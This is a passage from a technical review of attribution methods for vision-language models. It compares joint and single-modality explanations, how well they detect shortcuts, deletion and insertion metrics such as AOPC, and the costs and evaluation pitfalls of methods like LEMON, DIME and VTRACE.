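Hasić and colleagues scored how unusual each input's three signed terms were compared with a set of mostly ordinary inputs. The table shows how well this separated inputs with and without a shortcut (AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5). It also shows how well each method located the shortcut in the image, measured as the overlap between the highlighted or edited area and the planted one:

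| Method | Detection, digits | Detection, X-rays | Overlap, digits | Overlap, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | – | – |
| MULTIVIZ | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

InterSHAP detected the shortcuts almost exactly as well as CMA, so detection didn't depend on realistic alternatives. CMA's advantage was showing where the shortcut was. The interaction probably contributed little to detection, because when a shortcut was present, the interaction's share fell while the image or text share roughly doubled or more. A good measure of each modality's total might therefore be enough to find a shortcut that lies entirely in one modality.

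The test was small, with at most 15 inputs per group for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. It also suited CMA's way of locating shortcuts, because the real evidence contradicted the shortcut, so removing the marker was often enough to change the prediction. If a marker and a digit both indicated a 7, removing the marker might change nothing, and CMA would have to edit the digit as well.

Hasić and colleagues flagged an input for review when its terms were unusual enough to pass a threshold. A strict threshold flagged all the image shortcuts and 74% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. They acknowledge that the method may miss common shortcuts, since an input looks unusual only if most others are different. CMA takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one GPU, so it suits auditing a model better than explaining every prediction.

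### Shortcuts that use both image and text

A model can also take a shortcut that requires both modalities. Asked how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle, it might count all the red squares. Belsare and colleagues trained one model on grids of shapes where this shortcut always gave the right answer, and another on grids with extra red squares in the wrong places. The first model got every answer right on grids like those it was trained on, but only 49% on grids with the extra squares.

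DIME, *MultiSHAP* and MULTIVIZ all failed to show the difference between the two models. *MultiSHAP* placed 69% of its attribution on the relevant objects for the shortcut model and 62% for the model that used the positions correctly. For the second model, it also highlighted red squares that were in the wrong places. This may not be an estimation error, because *MultiSHAP* averages over masks that include ones hiding the blue circle, and the model may count every red square when the circle is hidden.

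Belsare and colleagues also expected interaction scores to rise as questions involved more reference objects, but InterSHAP fell from 0.92 with one object to 0.63 with three. They treat this as a failure, but InterSHAP measures the share of the output that depends on combining the modalities, and that share doesn't have to grow with the number of reasoning steps. The shortcut also requires combining the modalities, because the model must read "red squares" and find them in the picture. A high interaction score is therefore not evidence that a model combined the inputs correctly.

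### When a list and one number are enough

A table of pairs can be too large to read. CLIP with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens has 226 units and 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues reduce this to 2,556 pairs by keeping only the 72 units with the highest absolute scores in an ordinary list. This can remove an important pair. For example, a unit that lowers the score by 15 alone and has an interaction of 30 with a word gets zero in a Shapley list, because it is credited with half of the interaction. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) notes that Shapley-style pair scores take so much computation that researchers often have to group units or restrict which pairs they consider.

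A method can need less computation if it measures how each word changes an existing heatmap. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli do this by hiding sets of words and recomputing the attribution of the image patches. Since a caption has few words, their explanations of models like CLIP took about as long to compute as ordinary attributions. In the four-object test on a larger CLIP model, the best version of their method scored 0.90, compared with 0.79 for FIxLIP. They still warn that interactions place a greater "cognitive burden" on the user. The extra information can be worth the effort, as when MULTIVIZ's links between modalities helped people predict a model's output.

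A list leaves out little about how image and text work together if their interaction is close to zero because their effects are additive. A list with one signed interaction is also enough if one region and one word clearly account for that interaction. In the bad-breath example, the mouth and "breath" lead the list and the interaction is +30, so a reader can guess correctly which units work together.

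With several plausible pairs, one number no longer suffices. Suppose a caption mentions a dog and a cat, and a picture shows both. One model matches each word to the right animal, and another matches each word to the wrong one. If every matched pair adds 1 point and nothing else has an effect, both models produce these results:

| | Correct matches | Swapped matches |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each region and word | ½ | ½ |
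| Total interaction | 2 | 2 |
| Pairs with an interaction | "dog" and dog, "cat" and cat | "dog" and cat, "cat" and dog |

Only the pair scores reveal the mistake. A total of zero can also mislead, because an interaction of +30 for one pair cancels one of −30 for another. In such cases, a short list of the strongest pairs is easier to read than the full table.

How often interactions matter depends on the task. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) estimated how much of the information behind the decisions of 20 vision-language models came from the text alone and how much came only from combining image and text. Across six benchmarks, the combination contributed more than the text alone on MMBench, MMStar and POPE, while the text alone accounted for more than 60% on MMMU, PMC-VQA and Reefknot. These are benchmark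 averages, so an individual MMMU question may still depend on the combination. For a single input, four model runs with fixed replacements are enough to compute the total interaction.

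## How do joint rankings compare with image-only and text-only references?

A joint list and a pair of separate lists can explain the same prediction, so we need a way to tell which describes the model better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) repeats earlier research in noting that explanations have no ground truth. Researchers therefore usually test a ranking on the model itself, by changing the input in ranked order and measuring how the output changes.

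### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two such tests for image classifiers. Deletion starts with the full input and removes the highest-ranked units first. If the ranking is good, the output falls early and the area under its curve is small. Insertion starts with everything masked and restores the units in the same order, so a good ranking produces a large area.

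In the bad-breath example, the joint ranking is mouth, "breath", hair. The table compares it with the reverse order:

| Units removed or restored | Deletion, ranked order | Deletion, reverse order | Insertion, ranked order | Insertion, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 66 |

Joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area under them by the largest possible area gives 0.22 for deletion in ranked order and 0.57 in reverse order. For insertion, the values are 0.57 in ranked order and 0.22 in reverse order.

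Another common score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the output over all steps. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write it as

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{1:i})\bigr],$$

where $x_{1:i}$ is the input after the removal of the first $i$ units. For deletion in ranked order, the drops are 56, 66 and 66, so the AOPC is 62.7. In reverse order it is 39.3. A higher AOPC is better, whereas a lower deletion area is better.

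Petsiuk and colleagues replaced missing pixels differently in the deletion and insertion tests. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because restoring an oval region on a plain background can make the classifier predict a balloon. Starting from a blurred image raised the insertion scores of all the methods, so scores from different starting images are not comparable.

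According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion test favours maps that sharply isolate the most important regions, while the insertion test favours maps that also cover secondary evidence. In its experiments, a finer grid improved deletion scores and a coarser grid improved insertion scores. A method can therefore rank above another on one test and below it on the other because of its grid size.

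### Why one-modality and joint scores differ

An image-only test removes regions while the whole text stays visible, and a text-only test does the reverse. A joint test removes both. The bad-breath example shows what this does to the scores:

| Test | Units removed | Output at the end | Best possible AOPC | Worst possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | mouth, hair | 10 | 56 | 31 |
| Text only | "breath" | 26 | 40 | 40 |
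| Joint | all three | 0 | 62.7 | 39.3 |

A perfect ranking of the image regions scores 56, while a joint ranking that wrongly puts "breath" above the mouth scores 57.3. The joint ranking scores higher only because its test also removes the word, so the output can fall to zero.

Rescaling every curve to run from 1 to 0 still leaves the tests with different best possible deletion areas: 0.25 for the image, 0.50 for the text and 0.22 for the joint test. With only one word to remove, the text-only area is 0.50 whatever attribution score that word receives.

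Edin and colleagues found a similar problem in comparisons between models. They consider two models that add up four inputs, weighted 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The exact contributions are known, yet a perfect explanation has an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, which depends on fewer inputs. In tests on short restaurant and business reviews, the highest attainable AOPC was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the former but poor for the latter.

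Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order can reach for the same model and input, and to report where the explanation falls between them:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

This would give the perfect image ranking and the perfect joint ranking a score of 1 each. The scores would still measure different things, because the image-only score doesn't depend on whether the mouth ranks above the word.

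### LEMON's comparison on VQA v2

Qin and colleagues compared three methods that produce a joint list with LIME and SHAP applied to one modality at a time. The table gives the average AOPC for deletion on VQA v2, with the standard deviation across examples:

| Method | Test | CLIP | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | image only | 2.046 ± 2.885 | 0.309 ± 0.392 |
| LIME | text only | 2.795 ± 2.701 | 0.322 ± 0.303 |
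| SHAP | image only | 0.140 ± 1.924 | 0.305 ± 0.357 |
| SHAP | text only | 4.118 ± 2.838 | 0.445 ± 0.327 |
| DIME | joint | 1.279 ± 2.859 | 1.412 ± 0.652 |
| MM-SHAP | joint | 0.757 ± 2.533 | 0.991 ± 0.483 |
| LEMON | joint | 1.099 ± 2.838 | 1.373 ± 0.392 |

Qin and colleagues rank only the three methods that order image and text units together, and present the image-only and text-only results as context. If the table were read as a single ranking, the separate explanations would win on CLIP and lose badly on LXMERT.

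The reversal between the two models probably comes more from the tests than from the explanations. Removing both modalities from LXMERT can lower an answer's score further than removing one. But CLIP measures the similarity of an image and a text, which may be fairly high even when both are blank. Suppose the similarity is 25 for the original pair, 20 once the text is blank and 23 once both are blank. The text-only test would then end with a drop of 5 and the joint test with a drop of only 2, however good the joint ranking was.

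Comparisons within one test are sound. SHAP ranked words better than LIME did for both CLIP and LXMERT. LIME ranked image regions much better than SHAP did for CLIP, but the two methods were almost equal for LXMERT.

The joint methods were not evaluated on the image-only and text-only tests. One could have dropped the words from LEMON's list and tested the order of the remaining regions against LIME's, or merged LIME's two lists and evaluated the result in the joint test. Without these results, the table cannot show whether fitting image and text together makes the order of the regions better or worse.

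Even among the joint methods, the order on CLIP is uncertain. DIME leads LEMON by 0.18, while scores vary between examples by about 2.8. If each average covered 200 examples, its standard error would be about 0.2. Comparing the two methods example by example might be more precise, but the published averages don't allow it. On LXMERT, DIME and LEMON are again close, and MM-SHAP is clearly behind both.

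Qin and colleagues also tested MM-SHAP under somewhat different conditions. They ran LEMON and DIME with the same superpixel settings and the same budget of 800 masks, but ran MM-SHAP with the settings its authors recommend. Those settings use square patches, so each deletion step removes a different part of the image than it does for LEMON and DIME, which could help or hurt MM-SHAP.

### How did DIME produce one list?

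DIME has the highest joint score on both models, although it returns four explanations rather than a joint list. Qin and colleagues don't explain in the experiment's description or the appendix how they turned the four into one ranking.

The way a region's weights are combined can change its rank. Suppose a region has a weight of +3 in the separate part and −3 in the interaction. Adding the weights gives zero and puts the region last, while adding their absolute values gives 6 and could put it first.

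If the signed weights were added, DIME's combined weights would equal those of plain LIME, given the same masks and no feature selection. This is because DIME's two parts sum to the model's original output, and an ordinary linear regression fitted to a sum gives the same coefficients as fitting each part separately and adding the results. The best "joint" method in the comparison might then be just two separate LIME runs merged into one list.

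DIME never masks image and text units at the same time, however its weights were combined. Its result is evidence that a list made without joint masking can do well in a joint deletion test.

### What the explanations cost

For LIME and SHAP, Qin and colleagues add the cost of the image run to that of the text run, since a user who wants both explanations has to pay for both:

| Method | Model calls on CLIP | Seconds on CLIP | Model calls on LXMERT | Seconds on LXMERT |
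|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, both runs | 323,634 | 50.7 | 3,447 | 98.5 |
| SHAP, both runs | 401,100 | 37.3 | 1,798 | 24.0 |
| DIME | 180,857 | 61.3 | 263,610 | 42.6 |
| MM-SHAP | 96,030 | 9.8 | 103,622 | 30.7 |
| LEMON | 2,714 | 7.5 | 5,126 | 20.6 |

Qin and colleagues report that LEMON uses 35 to 67 times fewer calls than the other joint methods. That range fits CLIP, but on LXMERT the factors are about 20 and 51. They also report that LEMON is two to eight times faster. This holds against DIME, but LEMON is only 1.3 times faster than MM-SHAP on CLIP and 1.5 times faster on LXMERT.

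The call counts look unreliable because they don't fit the running times. On LXMERT, LIME supposedly needed fewer calls than LEMON but took almost five times as long. DIME made 76 times as many calls as LIME in less than half the time.

The standard deviations suggest that the call counter was not reset between explanations. For all three joint methods on both models, and for LIME on CLIP, the standard deviation of the call count is 57% of its average. LEMON's count should hardly vary, because it drew 800 masks for every example. But if each explanation takes $c$ calls and the counter is never reset, it reads $c$, $2c$, $3c$ and so on, and over 200 explanations the standard deviation of these readings is 57% of their average.

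If that is what happened, LEMON made about 27 calls per explanation on CLIP, which is plausible if each call processes a batch of masks. The ratios between the joint methods would still hold, but the comparison with LIME and SHAP on LXMERT would not, because their counts vary by only about 1% and appear to be true counts per explanation. The times are the safer measure, and LEMON was the fastest method on both models.

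LIME's separate image and text explanations were more stable across repeated runs than LEMON's joint list. On CLIP, the rank correlation between runs was 0.985 for LIME's image list and 0.953 for its text list, compared with 0.679 for LEMON. On LXMERT, the figures were 0.706, 0.920 and 0.602. Part of the difference may arise because a joint list can also change when a region and a word swap places. LEMON's lists were also no shorter on CLIP, averaging 20.0 units compared with 19.4 for LIME's two lists together.

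### VTRACE in image-only and joint tests

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, using Qwen3-VL-8B, and gave every method an image-only test and a joint test. The image-only test blurs image patches and leaves the question intact. The joint test also replaces question words with padding. Both tests remove or restore the tokens in 20 groups and measure the likelihood of the model's original response.

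Each cell shows the best score among the seven other methods, followed by VTRACE's score:

| Benchmark | Image-only insertion | Image-only deletion | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.563 → 0.600 | 0.384 → 0.352 | 0.554 → 0.581 | 0.204 → 0.180 |
| MathVista | 0.600 → 0.662 | 0.354 → 0.311 | 0.574 → 0.647 | 0.241 → 0.178 |
| MMMU | 0.627 → 0.665 | 0.417 → 0.379 | 0.629 → 0.660 | 0.178 → 0.159 |
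| MMMU-Pro | 0.604 → 0.645 | 0.413 → 0.378 | 0.584 → 0.619 | 0.212 → 0.181 |
| MathVerse | 0.644 → 0.684 | 0.341 → 0.296 | 0.568 → 0.606 | 0.241 → 0.187 |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.531 → 0.557 | 0.324 → 0.309 | 0.530 → 0.571 | 0.255 → 0.207 |
| **Change in the average** | **+6.8%** | **−9.3%** | **+7.1%** | **−18.0%** |

VTRACE wins in all 24 cells, which is demanding because the best competitor can be a different method in each one. It also did well on other models, with a few exceptions. On InternVL3.5-8B, for example, FlashTrace had a slightly better joint deletion score for MMStar, at 0.101 against VTRACE's 0.103.

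The absolute gains are similar, at 0.040 for joint deletion and 0.035 for image-only deletion. The joint gain is twice as large as a percentage (an 18.0% reduction) because joint deletion scores are lower to begin with. Every method, even ReAGent, which had some of the weakest results, scored lower on joint deletion than on image-only deletion on all six benchmarks. VTRACE's lower score on joint deletion (0.180, compared with 0.352 on image-only deletion) therefore does not show that it orders the joint list better than it orders the patches.

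In scoring, Yuan and colleagues also smooth the deletion curves by keeping the lowest likelihood reached so far if the likelihood rises again. This removes some noise but hides cases in which a group of tokens deleted later had been lowering the likelihood of the response.

They then removed one component of VTRACE at a time:

| Version | Image-only insertion | Image-only deletion | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
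|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting each modality's average | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| With direct links only | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without calibration | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Calibration improves joint insertion by only 0.008 and joint deletion by 0.013. Following indirect paths improves them by 0.140 and 0.086.

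One possible reason is that the balance between image and text was already reasonable before calibration, since the indirect paths move credit from the text to the image. The test may also not be very sensitive to the balance. If the most important patches and words fall within the first few groups with or without calibration, their exact order hardly changes the area. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

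### Is VTRACE graded on its own signal?

VTRACE's calibration and the deletion test both measure how much less likely the original response becomes when image or text is masked. Unlike the other methods, VTRACE therefore uses three measurements of nearly the same quantity that later determines its score.

The overlap is partial, since calibration pads the image while the test blurs it, and calibration adjusts only the balance between image and text. Even without calibration, VTRACE's joint scores of 0.602 and 0.200 are better than 0.573 and 0.222, the averages of the best competing scores in the main comparison, so the overlap cannot account for most of VTRACE's lead.

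Calibration uses response likelihood, so a small gain in response likelihood is expected and does not independently confirm that the new balance is right. This weakens the evidence for calibration. Yuan and colleagues added their path-counting method to IFR and found that it helped there too. Adding calibration to IFR or FlashTrace in the same way would show how much any method gains from those three measurements.

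Edin and colleagues note an existing criticism that deletion scores are themselves a kind of attribution, so a deletion test may partly measure how closely a method resembles the test. Methods that score by masking, such as LEMON and MM-SHAP, therefore have an advantage on such a test over methods that read attention weights.

Yuan and colleagues also built an image-only reference for four MMStar questions by blurring one patch at a time and recording the drop in likelihood. They measured the share of the total drop that came from each method's top-ranked fifth of patches. VTRACE's patches accounted for 50% and 42% in the first two cases, compared with 46% and 35% for the strongest competitor. VTRACE tied with FlowTracer in the third case and trailed AttnLRP in the fourth. This kind of reference misses evidence that appears in two places, because blurring either patch alone changes little.

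Another metric, MAS (Magnitude Aligned Scoring), evaluates the sizes of the attribution scores as well as their order. If the first group of tokens holds half of the total attribution, removing it should reduce the response's normalised likelihood by about half. MAS adds the mismatch $|r_k-m_k|$ to the deletion curve, where $r_k$ is the likelihood remaining after step $k$ and $m_k$ is the attribution remaining. In the joint setting, VTRACE improved MAS insertion by 18.4% and reduced MAS deletion by 29.6%, compared with 9.9% and 7.7% in the image-only setting.

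MAS is more relevant to a common scale than the ordinary areas, because a list can rank items correctly but get their proportions badly wrong. However, the ablation reports only the ordinary areas, so it does not show how much of the MAS gain comes from calibration.

### What radiologists' marks can check

Petsiuk and colleagues object to using human annotations as the main test of an explanation. If a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it, a correct explanation highlights the road and scores badly against a box drawn around the car. Agreement with people is still useful for checking whether a model uses the evidence experts consider relevant.

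Qin and colleagues made this comparison for a model that takes a chest X-ray, clinical text and vital signs as input. They included a finding only if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.7 and a radiologist had marked it on the X-ray with high certainty. This left 24 cases, each pairing a patient study with one finding: 11 of an enlarged heart, 5 of partial lung collapse, 5 of fluid around the lungs and 3 of oedema. Because the model and the radiologists agreed on all of these cases, the explanations may look better here than they would in general.

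The eight image regions with the highest positive scores covered a median of 97% of the marked area. High coverage is easy to achieve with large regions, and a median of only 41% of the regions' weight fell inside the marks. That share was 24% for partial lung collapse and 63% for fluid around the lungs. In 23 of the 24 cases, at least one of the eight regions lay at least one tenth inside a mark, which is a lenient standard.

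Moving the radiologist's mark to random positions on the same X-ray gives a better check on chance. The contrast between scores inside and outside the real mark was a median of 2.3 standard deviations above the average for the shifted marks. For partial lung collapse, the median was 1.2. Qin and colleagues did not run LIME, SHAP or another joint method on these X-rays, so the results do not show whether fitting all modalities together helped.

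The marks also cannot be used to check how the X-ray ranks against the text. On average, LEMON gave 68% of the attribution to the image, 26% to the text and 6% to the vital signs. But Qin and colleagues rescaled the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 before comparing it with the marks, so the result would be the same if every image score were a hundred times smaller.

In one oedema example, the model predicted the condition with a probability of 0.977, and the clinical text contained the word "edema". LEMON gave that word a score of 29.66, while the next word had 0.18. The published averages imply that the image received only about a quarter of the attribution across the three oedema cases. A radiologist's ellipse can show whether the highlighted part of the lung was sensible, but not whether the model relied on the lung or the word, or which it should have relied on.

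### Has anyone asked people to rank regions against words?

VQA-HAT, collected by Das and colleagues, contains marks on the image only. The nearest thing to a human reference for both modalities is *VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021), which contains eye-tracking recordings of 49 people reading questions and examining pictures. It covers 3,990 question-image pairs, each with recordings from three people.

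Sood and colleagues checked the image maps by hiding everything that people had not looked at. Two new participants answered 62.4% of questions correctly from the remaining parts, close to the 63.9% in the main study. Sood and colleagues then compared the human maps with the attention of five question-answering models, separately for image and text. For all five models, closer agreement with people on the question's words predicted more accurate answers, a link that researchers could not have found with image-only collections.

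Pooling the viewing times into a single list would not rank words against regions, even though both are measured in milliseconds. Participants saw the question first, by itself, and the picture afterwards. They had to read the question to understand it, but they could ignore most of the picture. A long look at a word may mean only that the word was long or unfamiliar.

User tests have a similar gap. Lyu and colleagues asked five people with some knowledge of machine learning to decide whether the text, the image, the interaction or a mixture was the main factor in each of 52 LXMERT predictions. The participants saw plain LIME explanations first, then DIME's. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.18 to 0.57.

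The question participants answered is close to the one a joint list is meant to answer, but neither condition included such a list. Everyone saw DIME second, after already thinking about the case. Nobody knew the right answers, so the study measured agreement, not accuracy. The MULTIVIZ experiment had no joint list either. No published study appears to have collected people's rankings of image regions against words, or tested whether a joint list helps users more than two separate ones.

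### A fair comparison

Deletion tests could at least compare joint and separate rankings on equal terms, provided that every method takes every test. An earlier example shows why one test is not enough. Region A adds 30 points by itself, while region B and a word add 40 points only if both are visible. The average drops in the three deletion tests are:

| Ranking | Image only | Text only | Joint |
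|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs, merged: region B and word, then region A | 55 | 40 | 50 |
| Joint Shapley values: region A, then region B and word | 50 | 40 | 56.7 |

The separate ranking does better on the image-only test because it correctly predicts what happens when the word stays visible, but the joint ranking does better on the joint test. A study that evaluated each method only on its own kind of test would not reveal this trade-off.

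Removing the text tokens from a joint ranking leaves an image-only ranking, and removing the image regions leaves a text-only one. Separate image and text rankings can be combined into a joint ranking if both contain unscaled scores for the same model output.

All methods should score the same regions and words and use the same replacements when computing their scores. The test should remove the regions and words in steps of the same size. Repeating the test with a replacement that none of the methods used is also worthwhile, so that masking methods gain no advantage from having computed their scores on the test's altered inputs.

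Comparisons should measure the budget in masked inputs rather than model calls, since one call may contain a batch of inputs. If a joint method gets 800 inputs, the separate image-only and text-only runs should share 800 between them. Comparisons should also report running time on the same hardware, because methods that use gradients or attention weights need few inputs but more computation and memory for each.

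For a single model, raw AOPC scores are usually enough to rank the methods within each test. Edin and colleagues found that normalisation rarely changed that order, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.99, although they tested only text classifiers. Comparing CLIP's results with LXMERT's requires normalisation, which takes many model runs. Their faster version needs about $BN^2$ runs for $N$ units, where $B$ is the number of partial orders it keeps at each step. With 48 units and $B=5$, that is 11,520 runs per example. Differences between methods should be measured on the same examples and reported with an estimate of their uncertainty.

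It is also necessary to check whether a joint test responds to the balance between image and text. One can multiply every image score by 0.1, 0.3, 3 or 10, which leaves the order within each modality unchanged, and rerun the joint test for each factor. If the result changes less than it does when switching from blur to grey, the test gives little support to any particular scale.
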